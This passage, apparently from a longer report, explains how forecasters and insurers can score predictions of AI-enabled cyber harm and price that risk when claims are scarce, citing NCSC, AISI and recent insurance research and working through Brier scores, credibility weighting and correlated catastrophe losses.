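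The forecaster should not simply replace 10% with 4%, because one year's count is noisy. With the monthly variation that CertiK recorded in 2025, the measured figure has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the forecaster's original estimate was uncertain by 5 points, a weighted average gives more weight to the more precise figure:

revised pass-through = (10 ÷ 5² + 4 ÷ 2.8²) ÷ (1 ÷ 5² + 1 ÷ 2.8²) = 5.4%

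If the test score quadruples again, the next prediction should be a rise in thefts of about 16%. That prediction depends heavily on how much thefts would have grown without AI. If they would have grown by 9%, AI accounts for only 3 points of the 12% rise, and the measured pass-through is 1%.

Forecasts of whether an event will happen need a different score, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. An indicator is useful only if forecasts that use it score better over many events than forecasts that just extend the recent trend.

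Several official warnings from 2026 are almost specific enough to score. In November, the head of the NCSC warned of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). "Unprecedented" sets a threshold, since the number would have to exceed every earlier one, but the warning still needs a probability, an end date and a named count of incidents. NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives a two-year window for AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, but one minor attack could arguably fulfil that prediction.

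The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of about 80% to 90%, so researchers could calculate a Brier score for the forecast once they had defined speed and scale.

AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which also gives a prediction to test. Mythos Preview was released in April, so an equally strong open model would be expected between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for such a large jump in capability. Running AISI's company-network attack on the best open models released by the end of November would show whether the estimate held.

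Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm have sometimes been wrong in opposite directions. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its capability forecasts during 2026 because models kept exceeding them. Deloitte's aggressive forecast for email fraud has so far been much too high. Two cases prove little, but anyone who both underestimates capability and overestimates harm is expecting capability gains to increase losses more than they do.

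### What insurers do when they have few claims

Insurers have to set prices before losses occur. Actuaries often combine a short claims history with outside information, using a weighted average like the one above. They call this credibility weighting, and they give the history more weight when it contains more claims.

That works badly when the risk changes faster than claims come in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. It mainly covers accidents caused by a customer's own AI agents, but insurers covering AI-assisted attacks have the same shortage of data. They could pay testers to attack the customer's real network with current AI models. Unlike a public benchmark, this would test the customer's actual defences and staff.

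Insurers also limit their possible losses while they learn about a risk. They can exclude it, cap the payout or charge more when a customer's safeguards are poor. Some have begun excluding AI losses, because older policies often cover them without naming them or including them in the premium. Exclusions protect the insurer but leave customers without cover, and they may leave the insurer with even fewer claims to learn from.

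Insurers have priced a danger with very little data before. Trout and colleagues say that insurers priced nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators set up shared inspections and pooled their incident data, and those with good practices got lower premiums. But nuclear plants change slowly over decades, whereas attackers may have a better AI model within months.

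The choice of denominator also matters to insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 recorded AI incidents grew by about 100% a year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by around 80%, so an insurer charging by use would see a falling risk even though the public would see four times as many incidents. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

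Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) created artificial claims in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* by simulating 25,000 jobs done by AI agents and estimating the loss from each with fixed rules. Pricing each job by the agent's actions and the customer's circumstances cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels they checked. However, the simulated losses come from the researchers' own rules. The small error therefore shows that the method can recover those rules, but only real claims could show whether they are right.

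Shared failures are harder to insure because selling more policies does not spread the risk. For example, 10,000 policies might each cost the insurer $1,000 in a normal year, but $50,000 once in a hundred years because of a flaw in software all the policyholders use. The average yearly cost is $1,490 per policy, or $14.9 million in total, but the bad year costs $500 million. An insurer that charges only the average would need more than 33 years of premiums to pay for it. Doubling the number of policies would double both the premiums and the cost of the bad year, so the insurer would need just as many years.

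Insurers therefore use scenarios for events that are missing from their records. They choose a failure that could hit many customers at once, estimate how many it would affect and check whether they could pay the claims. Trout and colleagues propose covering the largest losses through catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers and government backstops. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.
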